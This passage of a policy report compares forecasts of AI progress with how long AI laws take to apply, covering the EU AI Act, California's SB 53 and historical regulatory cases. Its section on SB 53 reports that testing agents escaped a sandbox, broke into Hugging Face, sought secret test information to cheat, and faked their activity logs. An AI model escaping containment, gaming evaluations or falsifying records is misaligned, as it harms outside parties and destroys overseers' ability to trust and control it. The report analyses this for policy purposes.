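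METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used that guess to put the AI-driven pace at 1.7 times normal, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that pace by November. Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, had at that time given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. He and his co-authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027.

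That is a large revision to base mainly on one report, much of which outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would also not have been surprised by a true speed-up as low as 1.3, in which case the same calculation would give an AI-driven pace of only about 1.24 times normal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most people who fear AI takeover still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised to see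 nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the forecasters have relied on benchmarks that overstate AI's abilities. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, because real work is messier than a test that can be scored automatically. He also finds that between June and October, the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than those trends implied.

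Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released comparable figures. So the best evidence for a sharp acceleration comes from one company and the best evidence against it from two others, and all three chose what to release. Laws requiring developers to report how much of their research is done by AI would help settle the question. METR's access currently depends on company policy.

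### How much changes while one law is made

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) over *m* months.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would have doubled about 7.3 times, or grown roughly 160-fold, in the 51 months between the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the first duties on general-purpose models. The real increase was probably larger. By Clark's account of METR's results, the horizon grew about 720-fold in under four years, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025.

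More recent estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. New York's RAISE Act will have taken about 22 months from introduction to application, enough at that rate for 5.5 doublings, or roughly a 45-fold increase. At the older seven-month rate, the increase over the same period is only nine-fold, so a modest disagreement about the doubling time leads to a large one about the systems the law will cover when it takes effect. California's twelve months allow an eight-fold increase at the faster rate and about a three-fold increase at the slower one.

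METR cautions that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That limit undermines the New York example, because a 45-fold increase on the 40 minutes Clark gives for OpenAI's o1, from 2024, would be 30 hours. Clark also reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought it reasonable to expect 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but METR's current tasks could not show whether she was right.

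A 45-fold longer horizon also does not mean a system is 45 times as useful or as dangerous. The tasks are mostly software tasks with a clear pass mark, and the measured horizon depends on the success rate required. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success, and most employers would not accept a success rate that low.

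The forecasts also change before the laws take effect. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month Hassabis said AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026, he had shortened his estimate to two or three years, and the Act's duties were still not in force.

### The chance that the milestone comes first

Clark's figures give values for F(a), the chance that a capability arrives before a duty applies on date *a*. He wrote that if pressed for "a 2027 probability" he would say 30%, which most naturally means by the end of 2027. He could have meant the chance for 2027 alone, but that would change little because he did not expect the milestone in 2026.

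On his forecast, a duty that applies from January 2028 has a 30% chance of coming too late. Delaying it to January 2029 raises that chance to 60%.

The expert panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it comes. Together, these imply a 40% chance by 2050. Spread evenly over the 24 years from 2026, that is about 1.7 points a year, so the same delay adds less than two points. This is only an illustration, because the panel did not say that the risk was evenly spread, and the 40% figure combines two medians that may come from different people. Clark and the panel also forecast different milestones, so the gap between 30 points and two does not measure how far they disagree about AI.

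When nobody knows the application date, each possible date needs a probability of its own. If the duty will apply on date a₁ with probability p₁, on date a₂ with probability p₂, and so on, the chance that it comes too late is

p₁F(a₁) + p₂F(a₂) + …

If a bill is equally likely to apply from January 2028 or January 2029, the chance that it comes too late is 45% on Clark's figures (half of 30% plus half of 60%). If each date instead has a 40% chance, and there is a 20% chance that the bill never passes, the chance is at least 48%. This is a minimum because a bill that never passes is too late whenever the milestone arrives, and Clark's 60% covers only arrival by the end of 2028.

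The same calculation works for the federal dates from the last section. If Clark's probability rises steadily during 2028, safety frameworks due in July 2028 have about a 45% chance of arriving after an AI that trains its own successor. On the panel's figures, they have about a 3% chance of arriving after AGI. If the rules for licensing auditors took until mid-2031, their chance of arriving after AGI would be about 8% on the panel's figures, which is high enough to matter to a legislator who thinks short timelines are mostly hype.

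### Where the calculation misleads

F(a) counts a duty that begins a week after the milestone as a complete failure. That is too harsh, because a company with a superhuman AI researcher would still have models to test and employees who might report a danger. Zvi points out that self-improvement has no single starting moment, though he thinks there may be a later point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. If a law kept half its value after the milestone, Clark's extra 30 points of lateness would reduce the law's value by about 15% of its full value. If the milestone led quickly to a loss of control, the law would keep almost none of its value.

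The weighted sum also assumes that progress in AI does not affect the legislative timetable, but it clearly can. California's recommendations of November 2026 cited dozens of incidents, and a frightening one could cut the time needed to pass a bill from two years to two months. If AI tends to cause such incidents shortly before it reaches the milestone, legislatures will act soonest when the milestone is near, and the sum overstates the chance that they will be late. But this requires a visible warning, and faster research inside a company may not produce an incident.

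The forecast itself is the input most likely to be wrong. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. The expert panel's median forecast for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and Mythos Preview came within twenty minutes of that before the survey had closed.

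These misses are mostly on benchmarks. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The panel defines AGI as AI that is good and cheap enough to compete with professionals across the economy, so its members could have badly underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics and still be roughly right about 2050.

Other forecasts expected progress too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Todd thinks company leaders have lately been only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged unlikely. In August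 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had run at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, but three months later it thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Models with many parameters can give a false sense of precision, but the August update includes one simple enough to work by hand. It subtracts one from the factor by which AI speeds up coding and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present factor of 2, a doubling time of five months and a factor of 20 for the automated coder. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. He thought the present factor could be as low as 1.04, which would move the date to about April 2030 if everything else stayed the same. The forecast therefore shifts by nearly two years depending on how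 much AI helps programmers today, which people could in principle measure.

### Between first capability and wide availability

For some dangers, when a capability first appears matters less than when many people can use it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between the two an *adaptation buffer* in her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A few companies reach a new capability first, at great expense. Others then reproduce it more cheaply, and eventually someone publishes a model that anyone can download. In the meantime, governments and likely targets can prepare. For example, software companies can fix the flaws that an AI hacker would exploit, and laboratories can screen orders for dangerous DNA.

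The buffer appears to be short. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best downloadable models are about four months behind the frontier. The AI Futures Project cites a lag of about seven months for Chinese developers. Both periods are too short to pass a new law, since even California took twelve months from introduction to application, but long enough to use one already in force. If a developer reports an incident within the 15 days SB 53 allows, the authorities would still have about three and a half months to warn others. An annual summary could easily arrive after the buffer has ended.

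The buffer starts when the company first has the capability, so the public usually sees only part of it. Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April.

A buffer also doesn't protect against dangers that can arise at a single company. If an AI system speeds up its developer's research or escapes its developer's control, the harm can begin while competitors are still months behind. Faster progress at the frontier could lengthen the buffer if the leader pulls ahead by using models it hasn't released. If competitors keep up by copying, the buffer could shrink, because progress that takes them four months today might take only two.

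## How laws go out of date before or soon after they apply

Passing a law early helps only if it still fits the technology when it applies. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them halfway through the negotiations. Legislators in both the EU and California identify the riskiest models by the computing power used to train them, but training compute now explains less of what a model can do. When AI agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. Fast technical change accounts for much of the trouble in the first two cases but little of it in the third, because legislators there narrowed an earlier, wider definition.

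### The EU had no category for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people would use it for. An annex listed sensitive areas, such as law enforcement, and specific uses within each, such as estimating whether someone will reoffend. The proposal imposed heavy duties on those uses. Emborg explains in her article for Verfassungsblog that a system outside the defined categories carried no obligations.

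This works for a program built to screen job applicants, because its developer knows what it is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know how each customer will use it. One customer may use the model to screen applicants and another to write software, and under the proposal any duties would mostly have fallen on the customer with the sensitive use. The company that trained the model would have owed very little, even though only it could test the model properly.

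The gap was visible before ChatGPT. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose language model, in 2020, and by 2022 national governments in the Council were drafting rules for general-purpose AI. But they treated it mainly as a component of high-risk products and left the Commission to decide later which duties should apply. The Council adopted that position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

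Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so in June 2023 it could still propose duties for the developers of foundation models, regardless of how their customers used them. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules and suggested codes of conduct instead, partly out of concern for European developers such as Mistral. Companies also lobbied to keep foundation models out of the Act.

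The December 2023 deal created two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have four further duties, which the Code of Practice later spelled out.

After ChatGPT's release, negotiators kept the EU AI Act's rules for sensitive uses and added rules for models alongside them. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, therefore overstates the change when he argues in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* that ChatGPT made the Act's original approach collapse. He is more convincing when he warns that a broad definition is no protection, because one that looks broad in 2025 may be irrelevant by 2027. The 2021 proposal defined AI broadly enough to include ChatGPT but attached no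 duties to a system like that.

The speed of AI progress was the main cause of the gap in the Act, though the drafters could have done more with what they knew in 2021. The Act's slow passage helped because it gave negotiators time to fill the gap. Political bargaining came later and affected how heavy the new duties were, but it did not create the gap.

The repair has since started to go out of date too. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the new rules cover "models", while more of the risk may come from the systems and agents that companies build from them. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, about 700 agents took part and many had been exchanging messages, so some of the danger came from running a large number of them together. A developer that tested a single copy of the model might never have seen that danger.

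### Training compute explains less of what a model can do

Lawmakers had good reasons to choose training compute as their measure. Researchers had found *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall at a steady rate as its developer adds data and computing power. A regulator could therefore roughly estimate a model's capability from the size of its planned training run. Big runs are also hard to hide because they need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few rich companies can afford them.

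Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by having a finished model generate a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. The extra reasoning takes computing power each time somebody uses the model.

Some arithmetic shows the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it generates. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which Caputo gives as roughly the amount behind the leading models of early 2025. Training then takes

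6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

The model's training computation is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and below California's 10^26. A 500-token answer from this model takes 2 × 10^14 operations. If the model first generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as many, and it may be right where the short answer was wrong. The model's legal status stays the same because the training total hasn't changed. A regulator also has no single large run to notice, since it would take about 900 million of the long answers to match the computation used in training.

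The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and Caputo thinks that phrase would have to be read very broadly to include reasoning at the time of use. Leicht's mid-2025 essay *A Moving Target* criticizes the Act more harshly, arguing that its drafters twice fitted it to the technology of the day and that it twice went out of date, first when attention moved to general-purpose models and again when developers turned to computation at the time of use.

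Both were writing when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest big training runs, and they may have overstated how sharp the break was. Developers teach models to reason at length mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and SB 53 counts that computation toward its threshold. The companies that spend the most on running models also tend to spend the most on training them, so the threshold still covers roughly the right firms.

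The best defence of thresholds is that they are only a first filter. On this view, they spare small developers and show regulators where to look, and regulators then use better evidence to decide which models are dangerous. The EU's threshold works this way on paper. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. Caputo doubts that the Commission will use this second route much. The EU's AI Office has limited resources, and without the threshold it has no easy way to tell which of many models deserve a closer look.

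California's SB 53 doesn't cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, whatever it can do, and the revenue test narrows the group further. In the Act's findings, which AGORA reproduces, legislators accept that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Developers also don't have to publish a new model's training compute, so an outsider often can't check whether it is above the threshold.

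In 2025 Winshell counted five companies that SB 53 would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. As long as the most dangerous models come from companies like these, the lack of a second way for the law to cover a developer does little harm. It would matter a great deal if a smaller developer reached the same capabilities with a cheaper training run and more computation when the model is used.

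Technical change explains the EU's difficulty fairly well. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force. That explanation doesn't apply to California, because Wiener introduced SB 53 four months after o1's release. Legislators there kept the compute threshold because a company can estimate its training compute before training starts, and nobody had a better measure that could also be estimated in advance.

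Compromise made California's law more rigid than its July 2025 draft. That draft, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers were large enough to be covered, but legislators removed that power in September.

### SB 53's reporting duty missed the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype the company did not plan to release. Branch (2026) notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off. The company was relying on a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from the outside world.

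According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the models escaped the sandbox by using a previously unknown flaw in a server that handled software packages to reach the internet. They then combined other flaws with credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the system was looking for secret information it could use to cheat on the test. The activity went undetected for days and also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

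SB 53 obliges a developer to report a "critical safety incident", and the Act gives four definitions, any one of which is enough.

1. **Model weights.** "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI described the theft of test information, not of a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt. The clause fails on both points.

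2. **Catastrophic harm.** This clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk quite well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and nothing suggests losses on that scale.

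3. **Loss of control.** The words are "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there was no injury.

4. **Deception.** A model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must have happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shown a materially increased catastrophic risk.

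The fourth clause is the difficult one. METR, which investigated the attack, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That looks like deception of OpenAI. The agents were being tested at the time, but the exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking ability.

The answer depends on whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that it did not, because the safeguards were off and the damage was modest. A critic could reply that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company while falsifying their records is the kind of evidence the clause was written to cover. The Act does not define "materially", and both readings are reasonable.

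California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR's findings came out later that month, so there was less public evidence on the fourth clause when he spoke. The office did not change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

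An agency swamped with reports of routine break-ins would learn little about AI, but the earlier draft, from July 2025, did not require reports of every incident either. It covered access to a model's weights whether or not anyone was hurt, loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and deception even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. Under that draft, the faked logs would almost certainly have made the attack reportable, and the damage to Hugging Face probably would have too.

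Legislators changed the wording on 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly voted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill lists the cuts made "to address opposition concerns", including one that limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Wiener's communications director told Winshell that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Wiener's office declined to say who was responsible for particular edits.

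The technology had not made this definition out of date when legislators narrowed it. New York's RAISE bill, as it stood that month, covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and a spokesman for its Senate sponsor said this could include events that had not yet hurt anyone. The only time pressure came from the approaching end of the California session. The sponsors had days to settle dozens of changes, and few people outside the talks had time to consider what each would do.

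### Whether SB 1047 would have done better

Wiener now thinks Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was the real mistake. He told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. The bill's text supports his claim, since it would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request. It would also have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

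It is much less certain whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that backed Wiener's bills, argues that California could have had mandatory audits and duties to guard against loss of control by now. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was running a dangerous test with safeguards off and only a sandbox for protection, or might have accepted the company's assurance that the sandbox would hold. Leicht adds that it would have been hard to classify the models of mid-2025 using SB 1047's compute thresholds, though SB 53 uses the same 10^26 figure and has the same weakness.

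The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also complicates Wiener's account. It was much lighter than SB 1047, with no shutdown requirement and no audits until 2030, but it would still probably have required OpenAI to report. The amendments of September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047, removed that duty. Wiener may have had no choice, since Newsom had already vetoed that earlier bill and the governor's office was in the talks. But for incident reporting alone, Wiener needed only the version of SB 53 that existed two months before the session ended, not SB 1047.

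Some opponents of SB 1047 have not changed their minds. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom in 2024 that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the attack that they did not regret the letter, and Khanna still thinks federal law is the better place for such rules.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California on 22 August to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a surprising reversal. Diario TI was more careful. It noted that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom had asked for state rules to match federal and international ones but did not name SB 53.

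OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That description closely fits the Hugging Face attack, and it depends on what the model does rather than on whether someone is injured. In the passage Engadget quotes, though, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor but not for a duty to report the findings to the state.

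Newsom's office answered the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act requires a yearly review of only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom asked officials in an order of 18 September how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

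### What SB 53 produced in its first year

The law had a slow start. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers from early 2026, reported that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime. In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that handled the bill, was saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

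Ziosi and colleagues reviewed SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment in November. They credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois and call it a critical first step. They also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to increase the number of people who can evaluate models independently. Ten months after the law's duties began, several basic questions were still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a safety framework has to be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive.

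The finding that incident reporting needs work is more persuasive because it comes from sympathetic critics. The lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the 2025 report that shaped SB 53, and two of his co-authors have since joined the Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic.

The law may have done more than outsiders can see, because incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary of incidents for the Legislature and Governor is not due until 2027. For example, OpenAI's summaries could have warned the state about risks from its internal prototypes. The duty to follow a published framework may also have made companies more careful. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. Although the attack was not reportable, SB 53 would let him seek penalties if he found that OpenAI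 had broken its own framework.

Most of what the public knows about the year's incidents has come from sources other than statutory reports. OpenAI chose to disclose the Hugging Face attack and to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A statutory report would not have filled those gaps, because SB 53 requires little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

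In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and the public learned of it only in September, when Reuters reported it. SB 53 did not cover that incident either, according to Mission Local. If OpenAI knew about the hijacking at the time, a wider reporting duty with a 15-day deadline would have required it to report to the state by mid-June, nearly a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

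## Earlier technologies that outran the law, and laws that were made quickly

California officials recommended stronger rules than SB 53's within a year of the law taking effect. A rule on stored email that Congress wrote in 1986 is still in the statute forty years later. But Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue thirteen days after the Treasury proposed it, and China brought rules on generative AI into force four months after publishing a draft. For both the bank rescue and the Chinese rules, an agency with staff and authority was ready to act, and opponents could not delay the measure for long.

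| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on email older than 180 days | Enacted, October 1986 | Still in force, 2026 | 40 years so far |
| US rule on small commercial drones | Statute, February 2012 | Rule in effect, August 2016 | 54 months |
| US remote identification of drones | Statute, July 2016 | Enforcement, March 2024 | 92 months |
| Recombinant DNA | Call for a pause, July 1974 | Federal guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months |
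| US bank rescue | Proposal, 20 September 2008 | Signature, 3 October 2008 | 13 days |
| China's generative AI measures | Draft, 11 April 2023 | In force, 15 August 2023 | 4 months |

Five cases can show how a delay happens, but not how often. A list like this makes lawmakers look slower than they usually are. People remember the email rule because it failed, while few write about statutes that suited their technology for decades with small amendments. The fast cases have the opposite bias, because rushed bills that collapsed are easy to forget.

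### Email older than 180 days

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 was an attempt to catch up with technology. The federal wiretap law of 1968 protected only communications that people could hear, so it was unclear whether messages between computers were protected. Senator Patrick Leahy called the 1968 law "hopelessly out of date", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on his bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986). He introduced a first version in September 1985, and Congress enacted the law thirteen months later.

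Under the Act, the government needs a judge's warrant to make an email provider hand over a message it has stored for 180 days or less. For an older message, a subpoena is enough if the customer is told at some point, and some agencies can issue subpoenas without asking a judge. The House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016), a report on a bill to abolish the distinction, explains that people in 1986 had little room to store email on their own computers, so the drafters treated anything left with a provider for more than 180 days as abandoned. The Senate committee understood that providers often kept copies for about three months, which made 180 days look generous.

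That assumption stopped holding as storage became cheap. When Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a free gigabyte for each user, people no longer had much reason to delete their emails. Police still needed a warrant to search someone's desk for old letters, but the statute let them get the same person's old emails with a subpoena.

A federal appeals court filled most of the gap in 2010, when it held that investigators had violated the Constitution by obtaining 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his provider without a warrant. The Justice Department soon began using warrants for email in all criminal cases and made that its policy in 2013. But the statute also covers state police and civil agencies, and the department can change its policy. It is hard to say how much harm the rule did before 2010, partly because investigators could get permission to delay telling the customer.

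Hardly anyone defends the 180-day line. The Justice Department told Congress there was "no principled basis" for it, as Salgado (2015) noted in testimony to the House for Google, *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*. The House voted 419–0 to remove the line in April 2016, but the bill stalled in the Senate over amendments that its backers would not accept, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2017). The Securities and Exchange Commission did object. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* explains that the agency investigates fraud but cannot obtain warrants, so it feared losing access to email held by providers. The House passed the reform again in 2017, and a bipartisan group introduced another version in 2026 (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails*, 2026).

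Congress amended this section through fourteen Acts between 1988 and 2018, according to the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, and none removed the line. Technical change had made the rule wrong by 2004, but it does not explain why the rule survives. The court's decision probably helped it survive by removing its worst effects and much of the urgency to change it.

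### Commercial drones

In a February 2012 statute, Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to integrate civilian drones into the national airspace by 30 September 2015. The Transportation Department's inspector general, Scovel (2014), told Congress that the agency had concluded by early 2014 that it would miss the deadline. He cited technological, regulatory and managerial barriers. *FAA Oversight of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014), an audit published that June, found that the FAA had completed 9 of the statute's 17 drone provisions, most of them late. Privacy concerns had delayed even the test ranges where the agency was supposed to learn how to fly drones safely among other aircraft.

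The FAA proposed a rule for small drones in February 2015. Avionics Today's *Five Important Points to Help You Process UAS Integration in the US* (2015) reported that the agency had over 4,500 public comments to work through and might not finish until early 2017, but it issued the final rule in June 2016. Of the 52 months between the statute and the final rule, the FAA spent the first 36 producing a proposal and only the last 16 on consultation.

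The FAA had decades of experience writing aviation rules and still missed a deadline of more than three and a half years for its drone rules, which is a bad sign for the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline. The drone rules were harder in one respect, because the FAA had to keep drones away from passenger aircraft, whereas rules on what a safety framework must contain are mostly about documents.

While companies waited, the FAA used a power in the 2012 statute to approve commercial operators one at a time. It had granted more than 1,700 exemptions by September 2015, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FAA looks to 2016 for drone rules* (2015). The exemptions let some businesses start and gave the agency experience, but each operator had to apply. The clearest harm was lost business. Avionics Today's *UAS in the US* (2014) reported that a federal audit had found the United States was falling behind other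 countries in regulating drones.

The 2016 rule did not settle how police or airports could identify the pilot of a drone they could see. In July 2016 Congress told the FAA to develop standards for *remote identification*, an electronic number plate that broadcasts a drone's identity and position. The agency published its final rule in January 2021. Pilots had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA held off enforcing the rule until March 2024 because equipment and approved flying areas were in short supply, so the requirement took longer than the 2016 rule had.

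### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, some of the scientists who developed the technique worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg met in April 1974 and asked researchers everywhere to pause the experiments it thought most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments that used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

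About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biomedical research, issued the guidelines in June 1976.

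Researchers observed the pause until the guidelines were ready, partly because the field was small and many of them depended on NIH grants. But the guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend experiments that required the second-highest level of containment. A citizens' board studied the issue, and in February 1977 the council allowed the work to resume under standards that Time called only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

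A federal statute seemed close for about two years, but Congress never passed a general one. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill for a national commission like the one that had regulated atomic energy. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts that the legislation died in a House committee, partly because the committee's chair and a subcommittee chair disliked each other. Supporters of a law also disagreed about whether it should override stricter local rules, the same dispute that now divides the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. Kennedy gave up in September 1977, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines soon afterwards as fears about the standard laboratory bacterium eased.

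The epidemics that people feared did not happen. This is equally consistent with the precautions having worked and with the view of James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, that there had been little to fear. He dismissed the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. The restrictions mainly burdened researchers. The Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis had to move his experiments to a more secure laboratory in New York, and some work went abroad.

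### The bank rescue of October 2008

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page plan on 20 September 2008 (The Balance, *Troubled Assets Relief Program*), asking for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets from banks. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed five days earlier, and the government had just rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan. Emergency loans like this one served as a stopgap while Congress debated.

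The House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, one day after the date on the draft text. According to a notice on THOMAS, the Library of Congress's website for legislation, the House web server was unavailable. ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008) reported that the Dow Jones share index fell 777.68 points on the day of the vote, about 7%, its largest one-day loss in points up to then.

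The Senate passed a revised version two days later, and on 3 October the House passed it with 58 more votes in favour than on the Monday. The falling market and new concessions both helped. ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Rescue Plan* (2008) noted that senators had raised the limit on deposit insurance and extended a long list of expiring tax breaks. The President signed the bill within hours.

Congress could act this fast because it left most of the choices to the Treasury. The Act let Paulson buy almost any financial instrument he thought necessary, and within two weeks he announced that the government would buy shares in banks. In November he abandoned the plan Congress had debated, which was to buy mortgage assets. The switch was probably sensible, since buying shares strengthened banks more quickly, but legislators had given the new policy little scrutiny. They had still improved on the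 three-page version of the bill by adding layers of oversight, limits on executive pay and some help for homeowners (The Washington Times, 2008). Congress rewrote the pay limits four months later and cut the $700 billion to $475 billion in July 2010.

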